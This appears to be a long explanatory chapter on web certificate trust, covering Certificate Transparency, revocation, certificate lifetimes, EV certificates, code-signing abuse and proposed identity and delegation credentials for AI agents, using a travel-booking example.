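Google learned of DigiNotar's false certificate because one user in Iran reported a warning. Certificate Transparency was meant to make such discoveries less dependent on luck. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, described the design while working at Google. Laurie is the same Ben Laurie who had found a false PGP key in his name in 1999. A certificate for bank.example now usually goes through these steps:

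1. The CA prepares a precertificate, a signed draft with a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA sends the draft to several public logs. Each log checks that the signatures on it lead back to a CA the log accepts.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is its operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed period, typically 24 hours.
4. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it, and gives it to the bank.
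5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the timestamps and refuses the certificate if it has too few.
6. Site owners, researchers and security companies run programs called monitors, which download new log entries and search them for particular names. If the bank finds a certificate it didn't order, it can complain to the CA and the browser makers.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that CAs and browser makers agree on, treat a draft certificate as a binding commitment. A CA therefore can't excuse a false draft by saying that it never issued the final certificate.

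To make tampering visible, the log hashes each entry, then each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. The log's operator signs that final hash. If the operator later altered or removed an entry, the final hash would change, and anyone who had kept the old signed hash could prove it. Showing that one certificate is in a log of a billion takes about 30 hashes, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one.

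PGP's keyservers also never deleted anything, and attackers filled them with junk. The check in step 2 protects the logs from this because a spammer would first need a certificate from an accepted CA.

Chrome has enforced logging since 2018. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs timestamps from two logs, and one valid for longer needs three. The logs must have at least two different operators. Firefox did not require timestamps on desktop computers until February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

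A timestamp is the log operator's promise to add a certificate to the log, and browsers accept the certificate before the operator has done so. An attacker could therefore use a false certificate for about a day before it appeared in any log. A dishonest operator could also show different versions of a log to different people. Hardman points out in *Where Trust Bottoms Out* that the main proposed defence, in which browsers compare the versions they have seen, could reveal people's browsing and has never spread widely. Requiring timestamps from two operators reduces the danger, because both would have to cheat.

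### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet company Cloudflare runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into internet addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. Fina said that the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address.

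The certificates were in the public logs, but more than 18 months passed before someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two people then reported them to Cloudflare, whose staff misfiled both reports. Its engineers noticed a message about the certificates on a public mailing list on 3 September.

Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice, since it runs logs itself and alerts customers to suspicious certificates. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company admits three failures. Its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. They also lacked good filters, and Cloudflare had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains. The owner of a small site, such as a bakery with one domain, could easily read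 the alerts but probably doesn't know they exist.

The mistake probably did no harm. Fina was on Microsoft's list but not on Apple's, Google's or Mozilla's. An attacker would also have needed the private keys, which Fina says it destroyed, and a way to intercept traffic. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse, though it could not have seen interception close to a user. Fina had already revoked nine of the twelve certificates, five of them within 35 minutes, but one of the other three had been usable since May.

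The discovery still involved luck. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that look up addresses do not, so Fina could have skipped the logs and the certificates would still have worked in any of those programs that accepted Fina. Fina was also a tiny CA. Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired certificates from the part of Fina responsible, while Let's Encrypt had nearly half of all unexpired certificates in the logs.

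The logs were more effective in a Brazilian case. The government-run CA ICP-Brasil announced in August 2024 that it would stop issuing website certificates, then issued an unauthorised one for google.com that November. Unmitigated Risk says Certificate Transparency helped expose it, but adds that monitoring depends on a small community of volunteers and is underfunded.

### Why revocation failed

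Finding a false certificate protects people only if their browsers reject it. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) explains why browsers accepted a certificate when the CA did not answer their revocation check. A hotel's Wi-Fi network, for example, may use HTTPS for its login page but block all other connections, including the one to the CA, until the guest logs in. A browser that required an answer from the CA would never let the guest log in.

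Because an attacker could block the check too, ImperialViolet compared it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check also typically delayed a connection by about 300 milliseconds and revealed to the CA which site the person was visiting.

Google therefore decided to send Chrome a regularly updated list of revoked certificates. This is harder to defeat because an attacker has to block every update from the moment of revocation, not just a single check during the attack. But Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) estimates that the list included only about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Google had meant to leave out routine administrative cases, but about half of all revocations come without a reason, so nobody can reliably tell which ones matter.

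Firefox now has a better way to check for revoked certificates. Since version 137, released in 2025, desktop Firefox has downloaded a compressed record of every revoked certificate in the Certificate Transparency logs. It updates the record every 12 hours, which takes about 300 kilobytes of data a day. So revocation can work at scale, but Chrome has far more users, and many programs other than browsers don't check for revocation at all.

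### Shorter lifetimes

Expiry works even when nobody notices a theft, because the browser only has to look at the date. In 2012 a certificate could last five years. The CA/Browser Forum has now set the following limits:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
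| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The last column gives the average time a thief can use a copied key, assuming that the thief is equally likely to copy it at any moment and that nobody revokes the certificate. If the certificate lasts *L* days and the theft happens on day *t*, the thief has *L* − *t* days left, which averages *L*/2. The average falls from 100 days in 2026 to about 24 in 2029.

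Actual exposure could be shorter or longer. Let's Encrypt's certificates already last only 90 days, for an average exposure of 45 days. According to *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, Let's Encrypt also offers six-day certificates, which would reduce the average to three days. But exposure can be longer if a site renews its certificate without changing its key, which Hardman notes is possible. The thief can then download the new certificate, which is public, and keep using the stolen key. A thief who still has access to the server can also copy a new key.

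Short lifetimes help less against a false certificate, because the attacker has it from the day it is issued. With a 47-day limit, DigiNotar's false Google certificate would have expired only three days before it was revoked.

Keys end up in the wrong hands more often because a domain changes owners or a site changes providers than because someone steals them. In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) looked for cases in which someone held a working key for a domain they did not control. They found over 300 such domains a day where the key had been compromised, about 1,200 where the domain had changed owners, and 7,700 where the site had left a company that managed its certificates. Someone could buy a domain, get a certificate for it, return the domain for a refund, and later impersonate the next owner.

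The researchers estimated that cutting lifetimes from 398 to 90 days would reduce this kind of access by 75%, although their more detailed results show total exposure falling by 29% to 67%. They had no data on how often anyone exploited it. One participant in the forum's discussion, *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, objected that these were "accepted risks by design", since site owners choose their hosting companies and have contracts with them. The objection is fair for hosting, but someone who buys a used domain never agreed to trust its previous owner.

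More frequent renewals also mean more work and more chances for a site to go offline by mistake. This is manageable mainly because software can now renew certificates through ACME. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 CAs voted for the new schedule, none voted against and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted were in favour.

### Removing CAs

Browser makers can also stop accepting a CA. In 2016, Mozilla and Apple withdrew trust from the Chinese CA WoSign and its subsidiary StartCom. Among other things, WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated algorithm. Two years later, browser makers removed Symantec, and even a large CA could no longer assume it was safe from removal.

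In 2024, Google acted against Entrust, which had hundreds of thousands of active certificates, citing years of compliance failures rather than a break-in. Chrome kept accepting Entrust's existing certificates but rejected those issued after a date in November, and Mozilla followed. This gave customers until their next renewal to find another CA, and Entrust arranged to supply them with certificates from a competitor, SSL.com. Chrome used log timestamps to determine when certificates were issued, so Entrust could not have evaded the cutoff by backdating them. In 2025, Chrome used the same approach on Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. Microsoft responded more narrowly to Fina that September, blocking the unauthorised certificates within about nine hours of Cloudflare's warning.

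Entrust's removal was more typical than DigiNotar's. Unmitigated Risk attributes 14 of the 16 removals in the WebPKI Observatory's data to failures to follow the rules. Browser makers have also acted on suspicion, removing TrustCor in 2022 after public concerns about its ownership and possible links to intelligence services.

A few companies could do all this because a website certificate is almost useless if Chrome or Safari rejects it. These companies also update their browsers automatically, so users don't have to do anything. One CA's certificate works as well as another's, which lets attackers choose the weakest CA. But it also lets a site replace its CA fairly easily, which makes a bad CA easier to remove.

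### Too much power for browser makers?

Hardman argues that Certificate Transparency has shifted trust without removing the need for it. Browser users still depend on CAs, but now they also depend on log operators, and browser makers decide which CAs and logs to accept. Google has an especially strong position because it runs major websites, a CA, the most popular browser and some of the logs. Until April 2022, Chrome even required a timestamp from one of Google's own logs (O'Brien, 2022, *Chrome CT Policy Update*). Hardman favours a rival system in which identifiers don't depend on CAs, but the description of Google's position is accurate.

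The history of certificate lifetimes supports the criticism. The CA/Browser Forum (2019) considered a proposal to limit lifetimes to about a year, which included the complaint that CAs as an industry had done nothing to reduce the risks to users. The CAs voted it down. Apple then announced that its devices would reject certificates with longer lifetimes anyway, and the CAs had to comply. No one voted against the 47-day schedule in 2025, perhaps partly because the CAs knew they could not stop it. Ristić (2024), in *Short-Lived Certificates Are Coming in 2025*, described Apple and Google as "forcing everyone to follow their direction".

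The best reply is that browser makers have more reason than CAs to protect users. Browser makers don't compensate the victims of a bad CA either, but those victims are their users, who may leave if the browser keeps exposing them to attacks. The browser makers were also right in 2019 that certificate lifetimes should be shorter, and leaving the decision to the CAs would have delayed a useful change.

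Having users to protect is not always enough, though. Microsoft's list included both Fina and ICP-Brasil, and ICP-Brasil had been making basic mistakes in public since at least 2020. Browser makers also seem to apply the rules unevenly. They shut out DarkMatter, a company linked to the government of the United Arab Emirates, although it had no record of false certificates. Yet they kept some government-run CAs with documented failures. I think a safer web justified the concentration of power, but the public now depends on how well a few companies use it.

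### Signing software without keeping a key

Sigstore, a free service that the Linux Foundation launched in 2021, applies logging and short-lived certificates to software signing. A developer who uses PGP may have to protect the same private key for ten years and persuade strangers that the key is genuine. With Sigstore, the developer logs in through an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and a program creates a new key pair in memory. Sigstore's CA, Fulcio, issues a certificate that binds the public key to the account and lasts only minutes. The program signs the software, records the signing in a public log called Rekor, and destroys the private key. People who download the software later can use the log to check that the developer signed it before the certificate expired.

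This leaves no long-term key to steal, and nobody has to inspect a passport. But the certificate shows only that the signer controlled an account, so users have to know which account should have signed the software and trust Google or GitHub to protect that account. Such a certificate would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because Jia Tan could have signed the release from the account users expected.

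Sigstore's adoption has been faster than that of PGP's web of trust in some places, but it is uneven. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, stopped accepting PGP signatures in 2023 and introduced signed statements of origin based on Sigstore the following year. The JavaScript collection npm supports Sigstore, but developers choose whether to use it. Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* reports patchy use outside the Linux Foundation's own projects, and many companies still sign software with keys they keep for years. Chrome won't load a site without a logged certificate, but nobody enforces Sigstore in this way, so a developer can ignore it and most users will still install the software.

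## Did certificates ever show who was behind a website?

A free Let's Encrypt certificate for bakery.example proves that the server controls that domain, but it doesn't identify who runs the site. Certificate authorities also sell certificates that name a company, and for more than ten years browsers displayed that name next to the web address. Certificate authorities and browser makers hoped that people would notice if the name was missing or wrong. Hardly anyone did, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar.

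### Domain validation and extended validation

With domain validation (DV), the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain. Software can do the whole check, which takes from a few minutes to a few hours. By 2018 the retail price of a DV certificate had fallen to about zero, according to a post on a Mozilla mailing list (Hardeman, 2018, *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*).

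Extended validation (EV) adds a legal company to the binding. Saltaformaggio and Konte (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse*, list what the CA has to establish:

- The applicant works for the company and has authority to buy the certificate.
- A government register lists the company as active.
- The company has existed for at least three years, or can supply extra documents.
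- It has a physical address and a working telephone number.
- It owns the domain.
- Its contact person confirms the application when the CA calls.

All this takes between a few days and a few weeks. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports that EV's main purpose under the industry's guidelines was to tell visitors which legal business they were dealing with. A secondary purpose was to combat phishing, in which a fake site collects people's passwords or card numbers. An EV certificate was never a guarantee that the company was honest.

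### A second Stripe

Stripe, the payments company, is a Delaware corporation. In 2017 Ian Carroll, a security researcher, registered another "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and bought an EV certificate for it from Comodo. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes Carroll as saying this took less than an hour of his time and about $177. Registering the company cost $100 and the certificate cost $77, according to Willison (2017).

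Comodo had not made a mistake. Each US state runs its own company register, so a name taken in Delaware may still be free in Kentucky, as *Final part of phishing with EV* explains. The three-year rule is meant to keep out shell companies, but a new company can get past it with extra paperwork.

At the time, Safari displayed the company name instead of the web address, so visitors to Carroll's site would have seen "Stripe, Inc" rather than stripe.ian.sh. The certificate made a fake site more convincing. Browsers that also displayed the country would not have helped, because both companies are American.

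Comodo, whose certificate business has since been renamed Sectigo, revoked the certificate in March 2018 and later apologised. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) concedes that Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone with the certificate. In April, members of the mailing list learned that another CA, GoDaddy, had issued a certificate to the same company. GoDaddy soon revoked it too.

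Hardeman was "aghast" at GoDaddy but agreed that it had followed the rules. Eric Mill, another member of the list, asked why the payments company deserved the name more than Carroll's company did. Hardeman replied that internet users who see "Stripe" expect the payments company. The certificate was accurate, but visitors wanted to know whether this was the Stripe they had dealt with before, and a company register doesn't record that. Laurie's users had wanted to know much the same thing about his PGP key.

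To fix this, CAs would have had to decide who has the better claim to a name. DigiCert (2018) had a procedure for asking the existing certificate holder about a new applicant with the same name, but admitted that the procedure was not well defined. Hardeman suggested publishing applications in advance so that others could object. That would have made EV slower, and a small company might have lost its legal name to a famous one. By August 2019, Mozilla had found no change in 18 months that addressed the problem (Hofmann, 2019, in *Intent to Ship*).

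### Hiding the name from Chrome users

Thompson and colleagues at Google tested whether seeing a website owner's name affected what people did. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from a random 1% of users, while another 1% was the control group. Each group included millions of installations. If people relied on the name, those who could not see it should have been more reluctant to enter passwords or card numbers.

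| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details used, when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Page information panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. Clicking the company name opened the panel, and Thompson and colleagues could not tell whether people clicked out of curiosity or by accident. They also looked separately at the 20 most visited EV sites and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found a significant effect on only one, where visits per user fell from 18.6 to 14.3 when Chrome hid the name.

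The people in this experiment were on ordinary sites and had little reason to be suspicious, so the result shows that a missing name doesn't alarm people when everything else looks right. Someone who already found a web address odd might still have looked for the name, but EV was supposed to help most when the address alone was not enough.

A survey by the same team tested a situation closer to Carroll's attack, showing 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. Some saw the correct country code beside the company name, some saw none, and others saw the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. How comfortable people felt logging in did not differ significantly between the groups. No more than 8% of any group remarked on the country code, and one person who noticed "MX" on the PayPal page still thought the page seemed legitimate.

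Safari had already dropped the company name in 2018. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* reported that Chrome planned to follow on 10 September 2019 and Firefox on 22 October. Both moved the name to a panel behind the padlock icon. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, acknowledged that no single study had proved the display useless, but found the research as a whole convincing. In the experiment, users without the name in the address bar opened that panel on about one in 5,000 visits, so almost nobody sees the name now.

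The European Union wants browsers to show owners' names again, and a revised regulation obliges them to recognise and display a European type of certificate for website owners. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) traces the dispute over this regulation. Mozilla objected that the certificates copy EV's flawed design, and browser makers also feared losing control over which issuers they accept. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) describes an amendment intended to protect browser makers' freedom to keep the web secure. Even if browsers display the name prominently, the Chrome experiment gives little reason to expect people to act on it.

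### Do phishers avoid vetted certificates?

The CAs' best defence of EV certificates is that criminals rarely have them, whether or not visitors look at them. Saltaformaggio and Konte at Georgia Tech checked 2,604,344 domains with EV certificates and could link only 382 to malware, blocklists or criminal forums. Sectigo says in *Study Finds 99 Percent Probability That Websites with Company Branded Address Bars* that one of its brands funded the study without conditions.

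Even the count of 382 may be too high, because the list includes legitimate sites that criminals had targeted, such as one belonging to the Bank of Montreal. The study's stated rate of below 0.013% is also wrong, since 382 out of 2,604,344 is 0.0147%, though the difference matters little in practice. More seriously, Saltaformaggio and Konte did not compare EV sites with similar sites that lacked EV.

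*Can a TLS Certificate Be Phishy?* (Hageman, Kidmose and colleagues, 2021) compared certificates on 10,000 phishing domains, 10,000 popular domains and 10,000 ordinary domains with little traffic. Weighted by how long they were valid, EV certificates made up 0.11% of the total on phishing domains, 0.14% on ordinary ones and 4.03% on popular ones. EV therefore distinguishes popular sites from ordinary ones much better than it distinguishes ordinary sites from phishing sites.

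The phishing figure may be too high, since VirusTotal, a scanning service, flagged only two of the 16 phishing domains with EV certificates as malicious. Hageman and colleagues concluded that EV is a meaningful sign of a trustworthy site. That is reasonable when a site has an EV certificate. But to catch a phishing site, visitors would have to treat a missing EV certificate as suspicious, and nearly every honest small site lacks one too.

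Phishers may also have had no need for EV certificates. Drury and Meyer (2019) found in *Certified Phishing* that phishing sites typically don't copy the company details in their targets' certificates. A free DV certificate already gave them a padlock, which many people took as a sign that a site was honest. In Hageman and colleagues' sample, 58% of phishing domains had a certificate at some point, compared with 37% of ordinary ones.

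In *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2021) posed as phishers and applied for certificates. Certificate authorities failed to screen out suspicious domain names, and rarely revoked the certificates the researchers reported, although the rules required them to. Still, the certificates were accurate, because domain validation (DV) only confirms that the applicant controls the domain, and a phisher does control the phishing domain.

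### Certificates that name a software publisher

If phishers ignored EV because it gained them nothing, criminals should try harder to get a certificate when a company name is useful to them. They do so with code-signing certificates, which bind a key to a software publisher. Windows displays the publisher's name when someone installs a program and warns about programs from unknown publishers. A valid signature can also help malware get past antivirus software.

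Criminals buy code-signing certificates. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future found them for sale at $299 to $1,599, with an EV version at the top price (Barysevich (2018)). Intrinsec's *The EV Signature Market* (2024) put the price of EV versions at $2,000 to $6,000. Stricter checks or growing demand may have raised the price, but buyers could still get them.

Sellers get code-signing certificates by registering a new company, impersonating an existing one, or stealing a certificate. Notes from an October 2025 meeting of the CA/Browser Forum describe shell and impostor companies as the main method and link theft to better-resourced attackers. They give the example of a small pizza shop with an EV code-signing certificate. Cyber Security News' *Actors Behind AppSuite-PDF and PDF Editor Used 26 Code-Signing Certificates* reported on a group that had registered its companies with legitimate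 documents, so a CA could examine those documents carefully and find nothing wrong.

In the largest study so far, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 11,797 certificates from publicly trusted CAs that had been used to sign malware. CAs had revoked only 17.56% of them. The researchers traced 238 to stolen keys, 184 to stolen identities and 114 to fake identities, but could not classify the other 95%.

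The split between stolen and fake identities is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues counted an identity as stolen if the company appeared in a business database and as fake if it did not. A shell company that criminals had properly registered would therefore count as stolen.

In April 2026, an attacker got around the checks by posing as a customer in a support chat and sending DigiCert's staff a malicious file disguised as a screenshot. The attacker stole 27 code-signing certificates and used them to sign malware, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DigiCert breach leads to theft of code signing certs used in*. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates in all (Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*).

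The other case involved a group Microsoft calls Fox Tempest, which signed other criminals' malware for $5,000 to $9,000. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) says the group created more than a thousand certificates through Microsoft's own signing service, very likely with stolen American and Canadian identities. One customer used them to sign a fake Microsoft Teams installer that gave attackers access to the victim's computer. Zhao and colleagues' data, which end in 2024, had suggested Microsoft was unusually good at preventing such abuse.

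Fox Tempest's certificates lasted only 72 hours, but short lifetimes protect users less with signed software than they do on the web. Windows continues to accept a program's signature after the certificate expires if a trusted timestamp shows that the signature predates the expiry. Expiry stops the attacker from signing new malware with that certificate, but malware already in circulation keeps its valid signature until the CA revokes the certificate.

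### Control of a domain

The certificate system reached almost the whole web by certifying that whoever holds a key controls a particular domain. Software can check this in seconds, and each domain name is unique, whereas several companies can be called Stripe, Inc. Certificate authorities have no such automatic check for who is responsible for a site. They still sell extended validation (EV) certificates, but a site works just as well without one, and browsers no longer display the owner's name prominently.

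Investigators can still often find out who runs a site. The registrar that sold the domain usually has the customer's contact details and payment records, and the hosting company may have logged the IP addresses the customer signed in from. Police or a party to a lawsuit can ask a court to order these companies to hand over their records. If the customer gave a false name but paid from a bank account, the bank will normally have checked the account holder's identity.

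This takes time and usually starts after someone has been harmed. Companies abroad may not have to obey the order, logs may be gone, and a stolen card or identity leads to another victim. Public records can also point to someone else. Saltaformaggio and Konte examined two suspicious EV domains whose apparent owners were active on criminal forums. The company and domain records for one both named the forum member, but the company record for the other named somebody else.

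False names can still help investigators when criminals reuse them. Zhao and colleagues found 3,484 groups of certificates that each appeared to belong to one holder, often under slightly different names. In the Fox Tempest case, Microsoft traced cryptocurrency payments to people who spread ransomware, and worked with the company that hosted some of the group's machines. Microsoft revoked the certificates and took down the group's website, but in its public account it identifies the operators only by a code name and their Telegram accounts.

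## How would an AI agent prove who runs it?

An AI agent can already prove that its request comes from whoever controls a particular web address, if the site it visits checks the proof. A free website certificate proves about as much. The agent needs further credentials to show which company is behind the address, what the user allowed, and whether a subagent still has that permission. Most of those credentials exist only in trials or drafts.

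### Six things to identify

"The agent's identity" can refer to several things. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, distinguish between the model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that someone has delegated to it. Accountability also requires knowing the operator and the user. In the earlier example of the traveller and the week in Lisbon, this makes six things:

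| What to identify | In the travel example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that the operator rents from a laboratory | A hash of the model's files, or a signed report from the hardware running it |
| Software | The booking agent, with its instructions and tools | A signed description or a hash of the settings |
| Running instance | The one copy, among thousands, that is handling this trip | A short-lived certificate for that process |
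| Operator | The company that runs the booking agent | A domain, or an entry in a company register |
| User | The traveller | A login, a bank account or a government ID |
| Authority | Book this trip for at most $1,500 | A delegation credential with the traveller's signature |

Knowing one of these doesn't reveal the others. Two operators can run the same model with opposite instructions, and a genuine copy of the operator's software may have no permission to spend this traveller's money. The model is especially hard to verify because the airline never sees its files. Developers describe their models in published model cards, but these don't prove which model is answering.

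### What does an airline need to know about a subagent?

In November 2026, two groups from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held a joint session in San Francisco. One works on OAuth, the standard that lets an app use part of someone's account without their password. The other, WIMSE, works on identities for running programs. According to Flanagan, they discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. When an agent creates a subagent to do part of a task, she says, what a service needs to know depends on the service's purpose, and nobody in the transaction needs to know everything.

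This seems right for the airline. To sell a ticket, it needs a valid payment and proof that the subagent may buy one. To control traffic, it needs a stable name for the operator, so it can slow all of that operator's agents at once. If the booking goes wrong, it needs a reference number that the operator can match to a particular copy and its logs. It doesn't need to know what the traveller and her agent said to each other.

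Flanagan worries about the privacy of the people behind the agents. She imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits their medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent forwarded the whole instruction to prove its authority, the airline would learn all of this. If the agent also used the same identifier everywhere, different services could combine what they knew about the person. A delegation credential should therefore contain only the limits the service has to enforce.

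### Booking the flight

This example combines features of several designs because no single standard in use covers the whole purchase. Suppose a company called Wayfare runs the booking agent and owns the domain wayfare.example.

1. Wayfare publishes a public key on its domain. An outside issuer has certified that the domain belongs to a particular registered company.
2. The traveller's phone shows her the terms of the trip. She approves them, and the phone signs a delegation credential with a key that her bank has already certified as hers.
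3. The booking agent creates a subagent to buy the flight. It signs a narrower credential for the subagent, allowing only flights and at most $900, and attaches the traveller's original.
4. The subagent finds a fare of $870 and sends the airline an order with both credentials. It signs the order with its own key, and Wayfare's server adds a signature with the company's key.
5. The airline checks the signatures and confirms that the fare and dates are within the limits. It also checks that the subagent's permission is no wider than the booking agent's, and that nobody has revoked either credential.
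6. The airline issues the ticket. Wayfare and the airline each store the order, the credentials, the time and the result of the checks.

The traveller's original credential might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Credential number | 58213 | Revoking the credential and noticing if someone uses it twice |
| User | A one-time identifier that the bank can trace | Finding the traveller later without showing her account to the airline |
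| Operator | wayfare.example | Matching the credential to the signed order |
| Agent's key | The booking agent's public key | Making a copy useless to anyone without the private key |
| Permitted actions | Book flights and a hotel in Lisbon for 3–10 May | Limiting what the agent can buy |
| Spending cap | $1,500 in total | Limiting what it can spend |
| Subagents | One level, with no wider permission | Limiting further delegation |
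| Expiry | 18:00 on 12 March | Ending the permission automatically |
| Status address | A page on the bank's website | Checking whether the traveller has revoked the credential |
| Signature | Made by the traveller's phone | Revealing any change to the other fields |

The airline has never seen the traveller's key, so like a PGP user with a stranger's key, it needs some way to tell whose it is. In step 2, the bank acts as the introducer, vouching that the key is the traveller's. A bank is convenient for this because it has already checked its customers' identities and deals with shops through the card networks.

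The $1,500 spending cap is hard to enforce when the agent buys from more than one seller. The airline can refuse a $2,300 fare, but if the flight costs $870 and the hotel $1,430, each is below the cap and neither seller has a reason to refuse. Narrower limits for subagents help only if the booking agent divides the budget correctly. *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes certificates for agents and bars subagents from having higher spending limits than their parents. But this rule compares each subagent only with its parent, so ten subagents could each have a limit of $1,500. Somebody has to keep a running total, and the card company is well placed to do so because it can see all the card payments.

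Payment companies are already working on this. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar writes that Mastercard's Agent Pay supports purchases by agents. He also mentions Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as contributions to a common standard that the industry has yet to agree on. Shikiar has an interest in the outcome because he heads the FIDO Alliance, which promotes passkeys to replace passwords and wants to extend that approach to agents.

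Record-keeping is at an earlier stage. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an individual draft on the IETF's website, proposes records that would let investigators reconstruct every step from the user's request to the agent's action, including each delegation. In July the IETF declined a request for a session on the subject, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). According to Flanagan, such a session took place in November.

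### Operators that vouch for themselves

Researchers proposed the main parts of this scheme before companies began to build it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggested giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that people dealing with it could use to look up relevant information. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) added the user's permission, proposing to extend existing login standards with linked tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation. Later designs differ from these proposals and from one another mainly in who vouches for the agent's identity and the user's permission.

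In the simplest arrangement, operators vouch for themselves. With Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes a public key on its own domain, as Wayfare did in step 1. Its agent then adds three headers to each web request: the signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the key. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. It can then allow, slow down or block everything from that operator's address.

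Meunier and Major (2026) designed the signature scheme in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* mainly so that a site can recognise a party it has dealt with before. They say a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

The minimum signature is also too weak for a purchase. It only has to cover the site's name, so someone who captured a signed search could reuse its signature on a different request to the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. To protect the order for the $870 ticket, the subagent would also have to sign the page's exact address and a hash of the order. The draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages.

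Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. If someone steals an operator's key, the operator can remove the key from its domain, but sites may keep using a stored copy until the copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

Web Bot Auth is already in use, although its specification is still a draft. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and is developing it, but may still change it. Individual drafts have much less standing, since anyone can submit one. Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), an earlier version by the same two engineers, carries a notice that the IETF does not endorse it and that it has "no formal standing" in the standards process.

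Sharif's APKI, one of these individual drafts, resembles the web's certificate system, with certificate authorities (CAs), public logs and revocation lists, but each organisation that operates agents would also run the CA that certifies them. A certificate would last one hour by default. It would list the agent's permitted tools, spending limits, underlying model and parent agent, and a trust score from 0 to 100 that falls unless services report good behaviour. If the CA revoked an agent's certificate, it would also have to revoke the certificates of all that agent's subagents.

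APKI would help the traveller less than this list suggests, because she signs nothing. A certificate may name the person who delegated the task, but the operator's own certificate authority fills in that field. If she disputed the $1,500 limit, the evidence would come from the operator, the other party to the dispute.

APKI would also require Wayfare to make an arrangement with every airline, because a service could accept only agents from organisations whose CA keys it had already obtained through a secure channel. An airline's existing certificate software wouldn't enforce the spending limit. The draft recommends marking the list of limits as "non-critical", which allows software that doesn't recognise the list to ignore it. Software written for APKI would have to enforce the limits, but few airlines are likely to install it for a draft with one author that was due to expire in October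 2026.

### Agents inside one company

A company can identify agents on its own systems more easily. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, gives each process a short-lived certificate. Before issuing one, the SPIFFE software checks details it can read from the machine, such as which user account is running the process and which software image it started from, so another program on the same machine can't get the agent's certificate just by asking for it.

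Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE the most mature technology for authenticating agents, and report that the payments company Block uses it in production. But SPIFFE identifies only the process, and doesn't show what the agent will do next or whether the user agreed to it.

OAuth handles the user's permission. An agent can exchange the user's token for a new one that names the user and the agent separately, so the company's logs show the agent acting on her behalf. If the agent reuses her original token instead, the logs can't distinguish it from her. The login service confirms that the new token is valid and can cancel it. An extension called CIBA lets an agent request approval on the user's phone long after she has closed the original page. This would help when a trip is about to go over budget, but Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with approval requests from large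 numbers of agents.

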